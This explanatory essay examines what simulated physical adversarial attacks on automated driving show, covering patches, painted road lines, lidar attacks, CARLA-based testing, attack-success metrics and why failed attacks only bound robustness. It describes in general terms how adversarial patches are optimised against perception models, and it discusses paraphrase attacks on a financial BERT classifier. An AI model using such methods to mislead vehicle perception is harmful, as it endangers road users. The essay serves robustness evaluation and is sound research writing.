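# What Simulated Physical Attacks Show About the Vulnerability and Robustness of Automated Driving

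## What is a simulated physical attack test?

An automated vehicle uses sensor readings to steer, accelerate and brake. Its cameras record images, its lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and its radar measures them with radio waves. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on these vehicles and divides the driving software into perception, planning and control. Perception finds and labels the objects around the car, planning chooses a path among them, and control turns that path into commands for the wheels and brakes. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an error in perception can lead to a wrong braking command.

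A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the world, or to the signal reaching a sensor, designed to make a perception system err. Examples include stickers on a stop sign, lines painted on the road, an odd object on a car roof and a laser aimed at the lidar. A common form is the adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that a computer has optimised to mislead a vision model. A patch need not look suspicious. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) worked a pattern into a picture of a red camellia so that a detector would label the flower a stop sign.

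### Attackers and victims

The victim is the model or complete driving system under attack. Before running a test, researchers write down a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The threat model in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) is fairly typical. The attacker has downloaded the image-processing model that the car uses, but has no access to the rest of its software. The attacker can print a patch and fix it to a road, a sign or a building, but cannot alter it afterwards or interfere with the car's GPS or lidar readings. The attacker wants to make the car stop or leave its lane. Because nobody is at the wheel, the patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes.

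A threat model's attack space is the set of all attacks it permits. A small change in the model's wording can greatly shrink or enlarge that space. For instance, requiring that passers-by not notice the patch would rule out most of the patterns this attacker could use.

Tests are classified by how much the attacker knows about the victim system. In *SoK*, an earlier review with the same short title, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) call a test white-box when the attacker has complete knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker can see none of its internals, and grey-box when some information is missing. Of the attacks they reviewed, published mostly between 2017 and 2021, 66.7% were white-box, 24.1% grey-box and 9.3% black-box. An attacker without access to the victim can still optimise a patch against a surrogate, a similar model that the attacker has, and hope that the patch also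 works on the victim. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues did this with a widely used object detector. They class their attack as black-box for the victim's model but grey-box for the whole system, because they knew part of its camera set-up.

### Why researchers test in simulators

Road trials of self-driving software are expensive and sometimes dangerous even without an attack. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, noted that equipping and running a single robotic car takes significant funds and manpower, and that some scenes, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. Attack trials are more dangerous still, since a successful attack may end in a crash. They are also hard to repeat. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, point out that each photograph of a real patch records only one position, distance and lighting condition, so covering many approaches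 to the patch takes a lot of labour. Wong and colleagues add that when a team has built its own car and course, other teams cannot easily check the result or tell whether it would hold for a different vehicle.

CARLA, the simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues released, became the usual choice. It is open-source and runs on Unreal Engine, a video game engine. One program simulates the town and renders what the car's cameras would record. A second program runs the driving software, which receives those readings and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. The researcher sets the weather, sunlight and traffic. The first version had two small towns with 4.3 km of road in total. The project has since continued to work on realism. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced a newer engine with better camera images, and *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF,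 2025) announced a way to re-render real scenes from recorded sensor data.

Attack researchers began using the CARLA simulator in 2019. Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Talk Proposal*, had already made a T-shirt whose printed pattern caused an object detector to label its wearer a bird with 98% confidence. They had to design the pattern on a computer, print it and test it, often repeating the process several times. A simulator could shorten that process and replay the same scene under different conditions. When they put the shirt's pattern on a simulated pedestrian, the detector again reported a bird with 98% confidence, but only from a limited set of camera positions. They then used CARLA to design a new pattern that covered the whole shirt, which worked from various positions and from further away. They acknowledged that a real adversary might find it easier to knock over a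 stop sign.

The shirt misled a detector, but it didn't change how any car drove. Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, tested the effect of an attack on driving. They painted black lines on CARLA's simulated roads, let a neural network steer, and counted lane violations and crashes. The follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019), shows why the search method matters. One simulated drive took 20 to 40 seconds, so trying every arrangement of two lines on a fairly coarse grid would have taken about 45 days for a single scenario. They instead used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of the drives so far and uses it to pick the next pattern to try.

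They also had to decide what the search should maximise. On a right turn, 9.5% of 600 drives ended in a collision when the search maximised the sum of the steering angles. The collision rate was 95.2% when it maximised the total difference from the unattacked car's steering, with the same road, car and kind of paint.

### One test from start to finish

The test by Wong and colleagues includes every stage that a full simulated attack can have. They attacked three driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. A driving agent is a program that turns sensor readings into driving commands.

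1. Choose a scene and a goal. The team picked locations in CARLA and expressed each goal as a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to what the attacker wants. For an agent that outputs a braking command between 0 and 1, the loss for a stopping attack is simply 1 minus that command.
2. Optimise a pattern. They drove the agent through the location several times and saved its camera images. A program inserted a candidate patch into those images at the right size and angle, then adjusted the patch's colours step by step to lower the loss across all of them. Further terms in the sum penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.
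3. Render it. They loaded the finished patch into the simulated world as part of a surface, so that the engine drew it in perspective and under the scene's own light.
4. Pass the image to the victim. The agent received each camera frame along with its other sensor readings. The team left the agent's code as its developers had submitted it.
5. Let the vehicle act. The agent's commands moved the simulated car, and the engine drew the next frame from wherever the car now was.
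6. Score the outcome. The competition's software recorded lane infractions, deviations from the route and the share of the route completed.

Many published tests stop after the fourth step. They record the model's output but don't examine how a car would have responded to it.

### Optimising over many views

A patch tuned to a single photograph tends to lose its effect as soon as the camera moves. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. They optimise the pattern for its average effect over many random views. In their notation, slightly simplified, the aim is to find the altered pattern $x'$ that gives

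$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original pattern and $y$ is the label the attacker wants. Each $t$ is a viewing condition, such as an angle, distance or brightness, drawn at random from a collection $T$. The first term rewards patterns that make the victim assign the label $y$. The second penalises patterns that look too different from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. At every step, the program draws a new batch of views, calculates which change to the pattern would help on average, and adjusts the pattern slightly in that direction.

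The method can also be applied to solid objects, because rendering a three-dimensional object can be one of the transformations. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. An image classifier classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as something else incorrect in 16, and as a turtle in 2. A printed baseball meant to be classified as an espresso was classified that way in only 59 photographs.

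$T$ is the researcher's guess at the conditions in which the camera will operate. Athalye and colleagues explain that they used an approximation because capturing the true range of views would require modelling every physical phenomenon involved. The approximation worked in their case. The optimisation does not account for anything $T$ leaves out, such as a sensor effect that the renderer does not draw.

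### Game engines and differentiable renderers

To find which change would help, a program computes the gradient, a list of how much the loss would rise or fall if each point of the pattern changed slightly. This requires working backwards from the loss through the victim's network to the image, and then from the image to the pattern. Neural networks allow the first step, but game engines prevent the second because they don't provide a way to calculate how each pixel depends on each point of a surface. A differentiable renderer is a drawing program that does, but it lacks the moving traffic, complex weather and ease of use that make game engines attractive.

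Boloor and colleagues got round the problem by searching without gradients, which is workable for a few painted lines but impractical for a patch with thousands of free colours. The more usual method is to have the engine draw a plain placeholder and paste the patch over it afterwards. Pasting is differentiable, so gradients can be used to design the patch. But the pasted patch isn't affected by the scene's light and shadow, and an error of a couple of pixels can change its appearance from one frame to the next. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) say in *ALLUDE* that evaluations done this way overestimate the strength of attacks.

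Researchers now couple the two kinds of software. *UnDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) connects Unreal Engine to Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer. Unreal draws the frames with the current pattern on the object, and the victim processes them. The program computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the image, then passes that gradient to Mitsuba, which holds a matching copy of the object and camera for every frame. Mitsuba propagates the gradient back to the object's surface and updates the pattern, which Unreal loads for the next cycle. The gradient at the surface is therefore computed from Mitsuba's copy of the object, although the victim processes Unreal's images.

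In a scene of a person walking through a park, the strongest setting cut a detector's mean average precision, a summary score for finding and locating objects, from 100% to 6.9%. When the pattern had to stay closer to the original, the score fell to 33.7%. The experiment did not include a car, but *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that does. A differentiable renderer supplies the adversarial textures, CARLA's renderer supplies the background, and the driving software's commands feed back into the scene.

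### Scoring the outcome

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of frames or trials in which the attack achieves its stated goal. For an attack meant to hide an object, researchers often count every frame in which the detector misses the object, including those in which it would have missed the object anyway. In *ALLUDE*, Phute and colleagues sampled 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and optimisation method. In 14 of them, the detector missed the object even without an attack. They excluded those 14 and counted 40 successes in the remaining 86, or 46.5%. Had they counted the 14 as successes, the rate would have been 54%.

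A high success rate, even compared with the untouched object, does not show that optimising the pattern helped. In the same work, a car in its ordinary paint was detected perfectly at night, but a random pattern hid it as completely as the optimised one did. The camera's path also affects the results. Attacks succeeded in 78% of the combinations with a fixed, elevated camera and in 20% of those where the camera flew past the object.

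What counts as a success also depends on the level of the test. At component level, researchers judge the output of one model, such as whether the detector missed a sign, while at system level they judge what the whole vehicle does, such as whether it ran the sign. Component-level results are counted per frame and system-level results per complete drive. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, for example, counted in how many of ten runs the car came to a full stop. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) lists object tracking, planning, control and a specific driving scenario as things a system-level test must include besides the model under attack. Of the works Shen and colleagues surveyed, 90.5% used component-level evaluation and 25.4% used system-level evaluation, with some using both.

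Simulated attack tests can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the victim processes a fixed sequence of images regardless of its outputs. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors record next. If the car brakes for a sign that is not there, it stays farther from the patch, so the patch stays small in the image. If it swerves, the patch may leave the picture. According to *AD²* (2026), the CARLA simulator handles this feedback by advancing in steps of a twentieth of a second and waiting for the driving software's response before computing the next step. UnDREAM's park scene is open-loop because its camera path is preset.

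### Two claims

Researchers use these tests to support one of two claims about real vehicles. A vulnerability claim holds that at least one feasible attack makes the real system fail. A robustness claim holds that no attack within a stated threat model makes the real system fail. With $A$ for the attack space in reality, the two look like this:

$$\text{vulnerability: } \exists\, a \in A \text{ such that the system fails under } a$$

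$$\text{robustness: } \forall\, a \in A, \text{ the system does not fail under } a$$

A team that has steered a simulated car out of its lane usually argues that automated driving is vulnerable to physical attacks, and a team whose defence has withstood every patch they tried usually argues that it is robust to them. Both claims are about real attacks on real cars, but the evidence for both comes from simulation, and it supports one claim better than the other.

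## Why does finding an attack prove more than failing to find one?

If a team hangs a printed patch on a real building and a real car stops for it, the team has proved that the car is vulnerable, because being vulnerable means only that some attack works. Logicians call such an example a witness. The proof holds no matter how many other patches the car ignored or how long the team took to find this one.

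No single test can prove a robustness claim. A car that drives safely past a patch has passed a test of that patch, but the claim covers every patch, sticker and object that the threat model allows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a negative goal for this reason. Anyone proposing a defence has to show that no allowed attack defeats it, and a critic can refute the claim with a single successful attack.

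For a fixed set of possible attacks, a system is vulnerable if any of them succeeds and robust if none does, so one successful attack proves vulnerability and refutes robustness. The attack has to belong to that set, though. Carlini and colleagues consider a defence whose developers claim it withstands changes up to a stated size. An attack that exceeds this limit may be well worth publishing, but it doesn't disprove the developers' claim. Similarly, a car might be robust to patches the size of a road sign but vulnerable to patches the size of a billboard.

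Programmers have long known about this asymmetry. At a 1969 NATO conference in Rome, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (*Software Engineering Techniques*, eds. Buxton and Randell, 1970). The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra also discussed exceptions, namely functions with a finite set of inputs, where a programmer can try them all.

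That exception rarely helps with images, because a finite set of images can be enormous. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses a common benchmark of small photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker may change every number by up to 8. Each number can then take up to 17 values, so a single photograph has up to $17^{3072}$, or roughly $10^{3780}$, possible versions. A driving camera's images are much larger and would have even more versions under the same limit.

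### What the step from simulator to road assumes

A simulated success is not a witness in this sense, because no real car has failed. To infer from it that a real car is vulnerable, a researcher has to assume two things about the attack that the search found:

- Someone can build it. The attacker can print the colours, reach the wall and leave the patch there long enough.
- Its effect carries over. The real system fails when it meets the real version of the attack.

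Inferring from a failed search that a real car is robust takes three assumptions, and they concern attacks that nobody has identified:

- Every attack in the real attack space has a counterpart in the simulator. If the threat model lets the attacker shine a light into the lens, the simulator must be able to draw what the camera would then record.
- The search would have found a working attack if the simulator contained one.
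- The simulator does not understate the effect of any attack. A real patch that stops the car must not look harmless once the simulator has rendered it.

It helps to put the part about the simulator's accuracy in symbols. Let $a$ be a real attack and $\hat a$ its simulated counterpart. Let $F(a)$ mean that the real system fails under $a$, and $\hat F(\hat a)$ that the simulated system fails under $\hat a$. The two inferences then need:

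$$\text{from a success: } \hat F(\hat a) \Rightarrow F(a) \quad \text{for the one attack found}$$

$$\text{from a failure: } F(a) \Rightarrow \hat F(\hat a) \quad \text{for every } a \in A$$

One working attack is enough to prove a system vulnerable, but proving it robust would require ruling out every attack. When a simulated attack succeeds, a team can check the assumptions behind the result by printing the patch and driving a car past it. No single drive can check the assumptions behind a failure to find an attack, because there is always another attack that the simulation might have made too weak.

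A simulator that exaggerates attacks makes successes less trustworthy but failures more trustworthy, because an attack that fails even when its strength is exaggerated would probably fail on the road too. For example, Phute and colleagues observed that pasting a patch over a finished frame tends to overstate the patch's strength, which is a good reason to doubt a pasted patch's success but a poor reason to doubt its failure. A simulator that understates attacks has the opposite bias, so a critic who objects that a simulator is inaccurate has to say whether it makes attacks look stronger or weaker than they are.

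The search assumption can fail even with a perfect simulator. In the right-turn experiment by Boloor and colleagues, a team using only the weaker search objective would have seen few collisions and might have concluded that the car usually coped with painted lines.

If an assumption behind a successful simulated attack fails, the result is no longer much evidence that the system is vulnerable. The system may still be vulnerable, since a different patch might work even if the one the team found is impossible to print.

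### Why a failed attack gives only an upper bound

Researchers who study image classifiers express the asymmetry as an inequality. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) explains that calculating it exactly is usually intractable, because it would mean ruling out that any allowed change causes an error. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images on which it fails.

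*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) sets the two definitions side by side. An image is robust if no misclassified version of it exists within the allowed range. An attack fails on the image if there is no misclassified version among those that the attack returned. Let $\Delta$ be the set of allowed changes and $D \subseteq \Delta$ the changes that the attack tried. An image that survives everything in $\Delta$ also survives everything in $D$, but it may survive $D$ and still fall to something in the rest of $\Delta$. Every truly robust image therefore counts as robust in the test, and some others may count as well:

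$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy measured under attack}$$

A stronger attack can lower the accuracy measured under attack, bringing it closer to the true worst-case accuracy, but no attack can show that the two are equal. That requires a lower bound, which takes a mathematical proof. Researchers who have both bounds can see how far apart they are. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of an image, using three attacks and keeping the most damaging one for each image. The remaining accuracy was still well above the level the researchers could prove, and the gap widened as they allowed larger changes to the images. They warn that accuracy under attack may be too optimistic an estimate of the worst case.

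Doldo and colleagues show how an attack can fail. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes an image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed range. Against an undefended classifier, the attack succeeded on half the images within three steps. Against defended models, some images took thousands of steps, and the team could not predict which ones would. But the attack often returned to an earlier version of the image. Because the method chooses each step using only the current image, it then repeats the same loop forever, and the researcher can stop. The loop proves that this search will never succeed from this starting point with this step size, though a different search might.

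The upper bound can be far above the true robust accuracy. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a model that kept 90.8% accuracy under attack although its true robust accuracy was below 20%. The researchers were looking for an extreme case, but a similar error occurred in an ordinary evaluation. The defence "ensemble everything everywhere", which combines a model's predictions from several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, kept about 62% accuracy on the small-photograph benchmark under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues suspected that the defence was hiding how an attack should change the image, and designed an attack to get around this. Accuracy fell to 11%. (An early version of their paper gave 4%, which they revised after correcting a mistake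 in their attack.) Stanislav Fort, who co-designed the defence, also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Salvatore and colleagues, which treats accuracy under attack as an upper bound because stronger attacks may remain undiscovered.

Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks very often fail because someone has applied them incorrectly, and that such mistakes are hard to notice. A programming error that weakens an attack makes the defence appear to work, which is the result its designer hoped for, whereas an error that stops a car from driving is obvious on the first run.

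Failures found in a simulator put an upper bound on the simulated car's robustness, but that bound may not hold for the real car. Suppose a search makes a simulated car fail in 30 of 100 scenes. The simulated car is then robust in at most 70 of them. The real car could be robust in more than 70 of the corresponding real scenes, because some of the 30 failures may be products of the simulator. It could also be robust in far fewer, because it may fail in scenes where the simulator could not represent the attack. Applying the bound to the real car requires assuming that all 30 failures would also happen on the road.

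### The same asymmetry without a simulator

Attacks on text classifiers show how much of the problem comes from searching alone, because they don't need a simulator. The attacker rewrites a sentence to change the classifier's label without changing the meaning, then tests the new sentence directly on the real classifier.

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) states the principle for paraphrase attacks. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning but changes the label proves, without any supporting theory, that a successful attack exists. If no paraphrase in a finite set changes the label, the attacker has learned only that this set contains no successful attack.

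They tried this on FinBERT, a classifier that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. A second language model judged whether each paraphrase was close enough in meaning to the original. They tested 185 sentences, with a median of 35 acceptable paraphrases each. With four randomly chosen paraphrases per sentence, they could change the label of at most about 11% of the sentences. This rose to 31% with 25 paraphrases and 39% with all of them. Someone who stopped at four would have judged most of the vulnerable sentences to be safe.

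The true share is probably higher than 39%, but it is hard to say by how much. Their mathematical approximation of the best possible attacker put it at 97%, but they caution that the approximation overpredicts successes, so poor searching does not explain the whole gap. The placement of the candidates is more direct evidence of poor searching. Along the direction in which the classifier was most sensitive, the largest stretch without any candidate typically covered 83% of the distance the threat model allowed.

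Running more trials of the same kind doesn't solve this. If an attack procedure fails in all of $n$ independent trials, then with confidence $1-\delta$ its true success rate is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

If all 300 attacks in a test fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack procedure's success rate is about 1%. A team that reported 300 failed attacks on a simulated car could fairly say that the same procedure would rarely succeed on further scenes of the same kind. As Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress, the bound applies to the procedure. It does not limit how often an attacker with a better procedure would succeed.

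A failed search can also prove robustness, at least within the paper's approximation, but only if the candidates cover the allowed range so densely that every possible attack lies close to one of them. The attacker's budget is the largest change in meaning the threat model allows. If every point in a slightly smaller range lies within a tenth of that budget from some candidate, and every candidate fails, then the classifier is robust against an attacker with 80% of the original budget. This extends Dijkstra's exception for finite inputs to continuous ones, because testing every input is unnecessary when the tested points rule out successful attacks between them.

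The number of candidate attacks grows exponentially with the number of independent ways in which the attacker can vary the input. If each has ten possible settings, two give 100 candidates and 32 give $10^{32}$. Trying every arrangement was already impractical for Boloor and colleagues' two painted lines, and a patch has thousands of colours to vary.

### A Bayesian illustration

Simulated tests do not prove anything about real cars, whether or not they find an attack. But a small probability model can show how far each result should change a reasonable person's opinion. The numbers in the model are illustrative and were not measured on any system.

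Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a real car is vulnerable within some threat model. A team then searches for an attack in a simulator. Three quantities determine what the evaluator should conclude:

- $c$ is the chance that, if the car is vulnerable, it has a weakness that the simulator can express. A weakness that the simulator renders too faintly to matter does not count.
- $s$ is the chance that the search finds such a weakness when the simulator can express it.
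- $f$ is the chance of a spurious success, in which the simulated car fails for reasons that have nothing to do with a real weakness. The model treats it as independent of everything else.

A vulnerable car can produce a success in two ways. The search may find a real weakness, which has probability $cs$, or it may miss it and produce a spurious success anyway, which has probability $(1-cs)f$. A car with no weakness can produce only a spurious success, with probability $f$. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which a success multiplies the odds that the car is vulnerable:

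$$\text{success: } \frac{cs + (1-cs)f}{f} = 1 - cs + \frac{cs}{f}$$

A failed search requires that no spurious success occurred, whether or not the car is vulnerable. That factor cancels:

$$\text{failure: } \frac{(1-cs)(1-f)}{1-f} = 1 - cs$$

If $c = 0.4$, $s = 0.7$ and $f = 0.05$, then $cs = 0.28$ and a success multiplies the odds of vulnerability by 6.32. For an evaluator who started at even odds, that raises the probability of vulnerability from 50% to about 86%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.72, which lowers the probability only to about 42%. The same test therefore changes the probability by about 36 percentage points if it succeeds and about 8 if it fails.

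| $c$ | $s$ | $f$ | Probability of vulnerability after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.05 | 90% | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 62% | 42% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 9% |

Even a perfect search, with $s = 1$, lowers the probability only to 37.5%, because the simulator still cannot represent 60% of the cases that matter. Repeating an imperfect search in the same simulator cannot bring the probability below 37.5% either, and after three independent failures it is already about 38%. To lower it further, the team would have to raise $c$, for instance by using a simulator that can draw more kinds of attack.

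How much more a success proves than a failure depends heavily on $f$. If spurious successes occur 30% of the time, a success raises the probability that the car is vulnerable to only about 62%. A broad simulator with a thorough search makes a failure stronger evidence. With $c$ and $s$ both at 0.95, a failed search lowers the probability to about 9%, which is substantial evidence that the car is robust.

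Failures can even become the more informative result. In this model, a failure changes the odds by a larger factor than a success whenever

$$f > \frac{1-cs}{2-cs}$$

With the original values of $c$ and $s$, that would require a spurious-success rate above 42%. With both at 0.95, a rate above 9% is enough. The asymmetry therefore depends on simulators missing many real failures and rarely producing spurious ones, and anyone who relies on it should have reasons to believe both.

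Simulators may produce spurious failures, and researchers who test driver-assistance software already try to filter them out. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ran test scenarios in three simulators and treated a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three. If each simulator had a 5% chance of a spurious failure and their errors were independent, all three would produce one together about once in 8,000 tests. Real simulators may share rendering methods and therefore errors, so the true rate is probably higher. The filter also lowers $c$, because it counts a real weakness as invalid if only one of the three simulators can reproduce it.

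Assuming that $f$ is independent of the search also overstates how much a success proves. An optimiser looks for anything that makes the simulated car fail, whether the flaw is in the car or in the simulator, so longer searches may find more flaws of both kinds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a spurious success, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one. If those ten attempts also made the search practically perfect, with $c$ still at 0.4, one success among them would raise the probability of vulnerability to about 61%. Readers cannot make this correction when a paper reports only the best patch from a long search and doesn't say how long the search was.

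The starting probability matters too. Zhang and colleagues write that all defences supported only by tests have eventually been broken, except those that train the model on attacks. Given that history, someone might start with a 90% probability that a new defence of this kind is vulnerable. With the original values, a failed search would then lower the probability only to about 87%. If there were good reason to think a system was safe, and the starting probability were 10%, a single simulated success would raise it to about 41%. That success would be strong evidence of vulnerability, but the system would still more likely be robust than not.

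### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

A failed search for attacks is some evidence that none exist, despite the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. But people can fail to find something that does exist. Biologists believed that the coelacanth, a large fish known from fossils, had died out with the dinosaurs, until a live one was found off South Africa in 1938.

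The philosopher Elliott Sober took up the saying in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). The philosopher Michael Strevens sets out Sober's argument in a comment, *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008), written before the paper appeared in print. Let $h$ be a hypothesis and $e$ a piece of evidence that one might find. Then

$$P(e \mid h) > P(e \mid \neg h) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(\neg e \mid h) < P(\neg e \mid \neg h)$$

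If finding evidence $e$ would support hypothesis $h$, then failing to find it must count against $h$ to some degree, because the probabilities of finding and not finding it add up to one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, makes the same argument in a passage quoted in the blog post *The Bayes Who Wasn't There*. He concludes that absence of evidence is always evidence of absence, though sometimes very weak.

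In the probability model above, too, a failed search lowers the odds of vulnerability whenever $cs$ is greater than zero. $cs$ is zero only when the test could not have found anything, as with a search for laser attacks in a simulator with no lidar. A failure in such a test leaves the odds unchanged, but a success would not be evidence of vulnerability either. A researcher who would have announced a success as evidence of vulnerability therefore cannot consistently dismiss a failure as no evidence.

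The saying often seems right because, in Sober's view, people use it to mean that absence of evidence is usually very weak evidence of absence. That is true of fossils, which form rarely and are hard to find, and of a search with $cs$ at 0.28. But absence can be nearly conclusive when the evidence should be plentiful and easy to spot. Dugald Bell, a nineteenth-century geologist who is often credited with the saying, argued in 1897 that the sea had not covered a certain region, because it would have left traces in countless places and almost none were there.

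Strevens interprets the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" differently. He doubts that statisticians would endorse a saying they know to be false, and suggests they mean that absence of evidence is not objective evidence, whose strength all competent people can agree on. His example is the search for a fossil of an intermediate species. If someone finds one, nobody needs to know how likely the discovery was to conclude that the species existed, because the discovery would have been impossible otherwise. If the expedition finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the animal was to fossilise and how likely the expedition was to find the fossil. Experts disagree about both, so they can't agree on whether the species probably never existed or the expedition hasn't looked hard enough.

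The two unknowns correspond closely to $c$ and $s$. Suppose two evaluators start with a 50% probability that the car is vulnerable and accept 0.7 for $s$, but one thinks $c$ is 0.1 and the other thinks it is 0.9. After a failed search, the first lowers the probability of vulnerability only to 48%, while the second lowers it to 27% and so has some reason to trust the car.

A simulated success, however, is less conclusive than the fossil, which has no chance of being a false find. If $f$ were zero, a success would make both evaluators certain that the car is vulnerable, whatever they thought of $c$. With $f$ at 0.05, the first evaluator puts the probability of vulnerability at 70% and the second at 93%. They now agree that the car is more likely vulnerable than not, but they differ by about as much as they did after the failure. On Strevens's account, a simulated success is therefore also partly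 subjective evidence. It becomes like the fossil only when someone reproduces the attack on a real vehicle and rules out other causes.

Strevens explains the saying but doesn't defend it. He acknowledges that it leads to a rather extreme position, on which a fruitless search is never scientific evidence that something doesn't exist unless the search covered every possibility. That standard would be too strict for automated driving. Evaluators can narrow their disagreement about $s$ by planting a known weakness and checking whether the search finds it. They can narrow their disagreement about $c$ by comparing the attacks that have worked on real cars with those that the simulator can express. Until they have done so, a team that reports a failed attack should also report exactly how it searched, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari advise for text.

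## Does an attack that works in a simulator work in the physical world?

An attack that succeeds in a simulator shows that a real car is vulnerable only if someone can build the attack and it still works outside the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains that no simulator is perfect, and that the difference between simulation and reality consists of many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical effect that the simulator gets wrong. An attack may depend mainly on one of those effects, so the same simulator can be accurate for some attacks but not others.

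Several teams have built physical versions of their simulated attacks and measured how well they worked. The results are fairly encouraging for the use of simulators, but the physical tests mostly involved household objects, scale models and small robots, and researchers seldom publish the attacks that failed.

### How a simulated success can mislead

An attack that works in a simulator may be impractical to build. *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a blog post from the company Two Six Technologies, describes a researcher's attempt to hide a person from an object detector with coloured tape. A program added simulated squares of tape to a picture of a person until the detector no longer found anyone. The researcher then made the outfit, which involved the tedious work of attaching about 70 small squares, and photographed it, but the attack failed. Every square had faced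 the camera in the simulation, whereas real tape follows the curves of the body. The simulation also had no shadows. A second design used larger, rigid pieces that the researcher hoped would keep facing the camera, but they didn't, and that attack failed too.

Other patterns need colours that a printer cannot reproduce or must be placed where the attacker cannot reach, but researchers can rule these out in advance. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an attack that hides roadside objects from a car's lidar, and discarded every target that was in the car's path or more than three metres above the ground. Such restrictions don't necessarily weaken the attack. When Yuan and Zhang gave printable colours more weight in designing a patch, its success rate in rendered scenes hardly changed.

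An attack may also exploit how the simulator renders images. A renderer can show fine detail more sharply than a real camera would record it, and optimisation can produce a pattern that relies on that detail. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, designed a camouflage pattern that hides cars from detectors. They point out that fine, disordered patterns tend to break up when a real camera views them from changing distances and angles, so they penalised abrupt colour changes. The penalty also helped in the simulator, where attack success was 13 to 14 percentage points lower without it.

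The victim may be unusually easy to fool in a simulator. A detector that learned from photographs may only just recognise a computer-drawn car, so that a small disturbance makes it fail. Testing the untouched object from the same viewpoint, as Phute and colleagues did, catches the worst cases. For attacks that only suppress the right answer, Yuan and Zhang also subtract the failure rate without the patch from the failure rate with it. But subtraction doesn't reveal a victim that only narrowly recognised the untouched object. To detect that, a team has to try the attack on real camera images. Conversely, a robot that learned its task in a simulator may be easier to fool in the real world, where the images are unfamiliar.

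Many patches work only from a narrow range of viewpoints. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) warned that patches printed on clothes could lose most of their effect when the camera's angle changed, so they designed a repeating pattern that covers the whole garment. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in a simulator, using a patterned object to lure a robot's gripper away from its target. A flat patch lured the gripper in 73% of runs when the camera started almost face-on to it, but in only 10.6% when the angle was above 70°. A solid object with the pattern all over its surface succeeded in 78% of runs at the first angle and 34.2% at the second.

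Yuan and Zhang found the same thing on a larger scale. They rendered patches in 59 single-object scenes and 28 street scenes, with 2,457 views of each. Attacks succeeded most often near the view the patch was designed for and less often as the camera moved away. Designing the patch over randomly rotated, shifted and resized views made it work across a considerably wider range of views, while using only blurred and noisy images made almost no difference.

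A patch that works from only one spot still exposes a real weakness. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers five metres in about a third of a second, so it may pass through the patch's effective range within a few camera frames. Errors in so few frames may or may not change how the car drives.

### Printed patches against rendered ones

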